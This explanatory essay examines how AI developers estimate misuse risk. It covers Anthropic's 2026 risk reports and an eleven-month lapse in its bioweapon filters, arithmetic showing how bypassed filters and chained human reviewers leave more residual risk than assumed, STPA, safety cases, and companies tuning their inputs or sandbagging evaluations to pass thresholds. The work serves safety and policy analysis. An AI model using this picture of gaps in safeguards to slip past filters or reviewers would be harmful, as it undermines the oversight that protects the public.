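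Anthropic began publishing risk reports in 2026. Its February *Risk Report* assesses residual risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe given both what the company's AI systems can do and the safeguards in place. The first company plans did not require such an assessment. But the report gives its conclusions in words, not numbers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development, and summarised its claim as a "very low" risk of catastrophe.

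In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' wishes, from "very low" to "low". The August report divides the expected harm from misalignment into several terms, each the product of three probabilities, but rates them with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low", so the products can't be calculated. Three "low" probabilities multiply to 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 10%, but to one in a million if it means 1%.

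Readers may not be able to tell whether a rating expressed in words has changed, whereas a number would leave little doubt. METR reported the February rating for automated research as "very low", but a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the rating "stays at" low. One of them may have simplified Anthropic's wording.

The August report also disclosed that a safeguard had failed. The failure lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As a result, Anthropic worsened its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but the rating stayed within "low".

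A small gap can greatly weaken a good safeguard. Suppose a filter prevents 99% of successful misuse, but 2% of conversations bypass it. The share of the original risk that remains is then:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 3%

This is three times the 1% the company would expect if the filter covered everything. The true effect of Anthropic's gap was probably smaller, since contractors are less likely to be attackers than anonymous members of the public. But a risk could easily triple and still be described as "low".

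No developer's 2026 risk report appears to state the expected deaths or financial losses from misuse of its AI systems.

### The case for numbers

Touzet and colleagues think developers should try to produce such figures. They argue that numbers make it easier to compare dangers, weigh them against benefits, find the steps of an attack where AI helps most, and state how uncertain an estimate is. They acknowledge that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones, and that people tend to trust precise figures too much. Most of the group works at SaferAI, which builds risk models of this kind.

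They support their case by comparing five industries. In each, they find that safety rules combine fixed requirements, which apply however unlikely the danger is, with estimates of probability:

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant survives a list of severe accidents, even if another safety system fails | Frequency of core damage and its consequences |
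| Aviation | An airliner can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of likelihood and severity for other hazards |
| Submarines | Tests and measurements show that the hull is watertight | New hazards without test records, such as lithium-ion batteries |
| Finance | Banks survive a severe recession or market crash chosen by regulators | Chance of losses above a set amount |
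| Cybersecurity | Companies score known software flaws by severity | Expected financial losses per year |

The comparison is convincing for the first three industries. The last two fit less well, because a severity score is not a guarantee and a bank that survives one hypothetical recession may fail in a different one.

Finance offers a useful lesson about which number to report. A bank's "value at risk" is the loss it expects not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. This leaves out how bad the other 5% could be, so banks also calculate the average loss on those days. The two measures would differ greatly for bioterrorism. In Righetti's AI scenario, an epidemic happens in about 1% of years and kills 2.5 million people on average. The 95% figure would therefore be zero deaths. But one in five of the worst 5% of years would have an epidemic, so the average over those years would be about 500,000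 deaths.

The US Navy's submarine programme is the strictest of the five. It certifies a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, which rules out probabilistic estimates. By that standard, a laboratory trial would count as evidence about AI misuse, but an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic would not.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both kinds of rule, and that the probability of the worst outcomes has to be zero. A fixed requirement can't guarantee that, because it ensures only that a system can handle the events on a list. American reactors had to survive a large pipe break, but at Three Mile Island the operators mishandled a small leak and half the core melted. For AI misuse, a regulator could ban companies from offering systems above a capability threshold for public download. Inspectors could check that rule, and it would probably reduce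 the risk, but attackers could still steal the system or use another one.

Touzet and colleagues describe one option in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a preset limit before allowing a release. This relies on the estimates much more directly than Koessler and colleagues thought wise in 2024. Whether it would work depends on how much the estimates have improved since then, and on the strength of several objections to quantifying such risks at all.

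### No record to count

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can estimate a probability from a reference class, which is a set of similar past events, or from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so these estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

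The argument applies less strongly to misuse. Researchers can count science graduates and run laboratory trials without a record of AI-assisted epidemics, just as Rasmussen's team could count pump failures without a record of core melts. But there is no obvious reference class for estimating the number of attempts, and the two rates in Righetti's report differ by a factor of 30.

Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already judge what risk is acceptable whenever they release a system, but putting a number on that judgement does not make it more reliable. A calculation is more helpful if it shows how large the unknown quantity must be to change the decision. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises science graduates' success by 10 points. Under the 0.1-point limit, the system is too dangerous if more than one science graduate in 100 million attempts an attack each year. With 20 million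 science graduates in the world, that is one attempt every five years. Experts may agree on whether the true figure is above or below this even if they cannot agree on the figure.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object that the AI field borrows the idea of risk thresholds from industries such as nuclear power without supplying the evidence those industries must provide. Both are from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry.

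Much more evidence is available for checking a limit on nuclear accidents than one on AI-assisted epidemics. To be 95% confident that core melts happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, regulators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. The world's reactors add roughly 400 reactor-years each year, so this would take about 75 years. Nuclear engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. If the limit concerns the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic anywhere in the world, each year gives only one observation. It would take 3,000 years without such an epidemic to show with the same confidence that the annual chance was below 1 in 1,000.

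Nuclear regulators also set targets before they could check whether reactors met them, so defenders of thresholds can cite them as a precedent. The precedent isn't entirely reassuring, because Rasmussen's team later estimated that core melts were fifty times more frequent than the AEC's informal target allowed.

A better reply is to set some limits on events that happen often enough to be counted. A regulator could limit how often testers get past a safety filter, or how long a filter outage may go unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for similar reasons. These limits would not directly restrict the number of deaths, but outsiders could check whether a company had met them.

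### Harm without a broken part

Risk chains and event trees usually describe a disaster as a series of failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, so analysts cannot establish it by examining each part separately.

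Suppose an AI company's filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, and its human reviewers recognise 90% of those they read. If the filter sends the reviewers only the requests it has caught, they never see the ones it missed, and 5% of dangerous requests get through. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure, even though the filter and the reviewers both perform exactly as measured.

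Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller, which may be a person or a program, the process it controls, and the information it gets back. The analyst then asks how each action by a controller could be unsafe, and what might cause that. For the decision to suspend a suspicious user's account, the answers might look like this:

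| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The user spreads requests over several accounts, and reviewers see each account separately |
| Someone takes it when they shouldn't | Reviewers suspend so many genuine scientists that managers weaken the filter for everyone |
| It comes too late | Reviewers work through a backlog while the user continues |
| It ends too soon | Another team restores the account without seeing the reviewers' notes |

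Touzet and colleagues give a similar example, in which an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure while the human override is delayed. Analysts using STPA also look for missing information. In the case of Anthropic's contractors, they would ask what signal should have alerted the company that its filters were off, and why nobody received or acted on it for eleven months.

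An event tree can represent the filter and reviewers correctly if the analyst knows what the reviewers see. The analyst would then set the chance that they catch a request the filter has missed at zero instead of 90%. STPA makes the analyst more likely to discover what the reviewers see, but it does not estimate how often any of the problems in the table will occur. It therefore cannot show which to fix first or whether the remaining risk is below a limit. Touzet and colleagues treat STPA as a way to build scenarios that analysts can then try to quantify.

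STPA is also better suited to analyzing the company than its attackers. The company can redesign its own reviews, but none of its control loops includes a criminal who decides to use a competitor's system. Engineers have adapted the method to security, and a careful analyst can add attackers to the diagram, but someone still has to imagine what those attackers would do.

### Adjusting the inputs

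If a company may not release a profitable AI system until its estimated risk falls below a limit, it has a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider this one of the main objections to risk thresholds, because the inputs are so uncertain that the company has wide discretion in choosing their values.

Small changes to a model's inputs can greatly lower its risk estimate. The ransomware model had ten uncertain quantities. If a company multiplied ten such quantities together and chose a value 20% lower for each, the result would fall by 89%, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. Each choice would look reasonable by itself, since experts often disagree by much more than 20%.

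Koessler and colleagues suggest several defences. Regulators could require outside assessors, check the estimates, or make their own. Companies could also ask different people about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor knows which answer will bring the total below the limit. But the company might still choose the scenarios, the formula and the way to average the answers, and any of these choices could change the total more than the assessors' answers do.

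Developers still have an incentive to score low under capability thresholds, and they can do so by putting less effort into getting the best performance from their systems. The EU code tries to limit this by asking for independent evaluators and a larger safety margin where tests may have understated a system's abilities. Outsiders with access to the system can also repeat a capability test. They cannot check a company's guess about the number of attackers this way, but if the company publishes the inputs to its risk estimate, and not just a rating such as "low", they can substitute their own and see whether the system still passes.

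### When the model itself is wrong

Even an honest company can make a mistake in its model. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. One of their examples was the assurance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. If physicists calculate a tiny probability of disaster, that figure is only the probability given that their argument is sound. The total is:

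P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. The next table varies the assumptions:

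| Model's estimate | Chance that the model is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10 | 10,900 in a million |

In the second row, the model's estimate is a thousand times lower than in the first, but the total barely changes. Checking the model for mistakes, as in the third row, lowers the total much more.

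A second model could help, but only if it is unlikely to have the same flaws as the first. If two models both give one in a million and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the total falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. Flaws that affect both models are common-cause failures, like those that disable several generators at once. If half of the possible flaws are of this kind, the total falls only to 6 in a million.

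The argument's weak point is that somebody has to guess the risk if the model is flawed. But anyone who claims that a risk is extremely small has to make a similar guess, at least implicitly. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the total in the first row can fall to 2 in a million only if the risk under a flawed model is at most 1 in 10,000.

The argument weakens very low estimates most. A figure of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but it can be too low by much more. An estimate of 1% is less sensitive, as the last row of the table shows, where the total is only 9% higher. Righetti's estimates are closer to this case, and his inputs could be wrong in either direction. Fouchier's claim that an infection would spread from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years is much more sensitive. If there were a 1% chance that he was wrong and that the true risk was 1 in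 10,000 a year, the total would be about one in a million a year, or 33,000 times his estimate.

The EU code allows for this problem in general terms by requiring a company's safety margin to take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That history gives some evidence of how often such models are flawed, but for AI misuse it is still very short.

### Arguing that a system is safe

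A company can also defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writers start with a main claim, such as "this system will not enable a major cyber attack", and divide it into smaller claims, each with supporting evidence. They must also consider "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument fail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

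A risk model starts from the ways that harm could happen and estimates how likely they are, while a safety case needs only enough evidence to support its conclusion. For example, if tests show that an AI system cannot help with an essential step of a cyber attack, the developer can argue that it is safe without estimating how many criminals exist. The argument may fail if the tests were not rigorous enough or if criminals could give the system tools that the testers did not use.

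Touzet and colleagues warn that a persuasive safety case can draw attention away from dangers nobody has examined. They cite Leveson's concern that people trying to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is. She would prefer them to try to show that it is unsafe. Safety cases also often substitute a testable claim for an untestable one. For example, "criminals will not get useful help" might become "our testers did not get useful help in 200 hours", although many criminals could spend far longer trying.

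Numbers do not necessarily solve these problems. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and its writers are 95% confident in each. They can then be only about 60% confident that all ten are true. To be 95% confident overall, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim. Touzet and colleagues accept that risk models face a similar difficulty, because a precise total requires precise inputs. But a risk model can still be useful when its result is a wide range, whereas a safety case with 60% confidence has not shown that the system is safe.

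The two methods can work together, since a developer could use a risk model as evidence that it has found the main dangers and reduced them to an acceptable level. This becomes more important as AI systems improve. Once a system passes the tests, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to help attackers, and must instead show that its safeguards work and that few attackers will get past them. That depends on the number of attempts and their success rate, which a risk model also estimates. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with automated research in August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests had saturated, meaning its AI systems scored too highly for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk as "low", but with less conviction.
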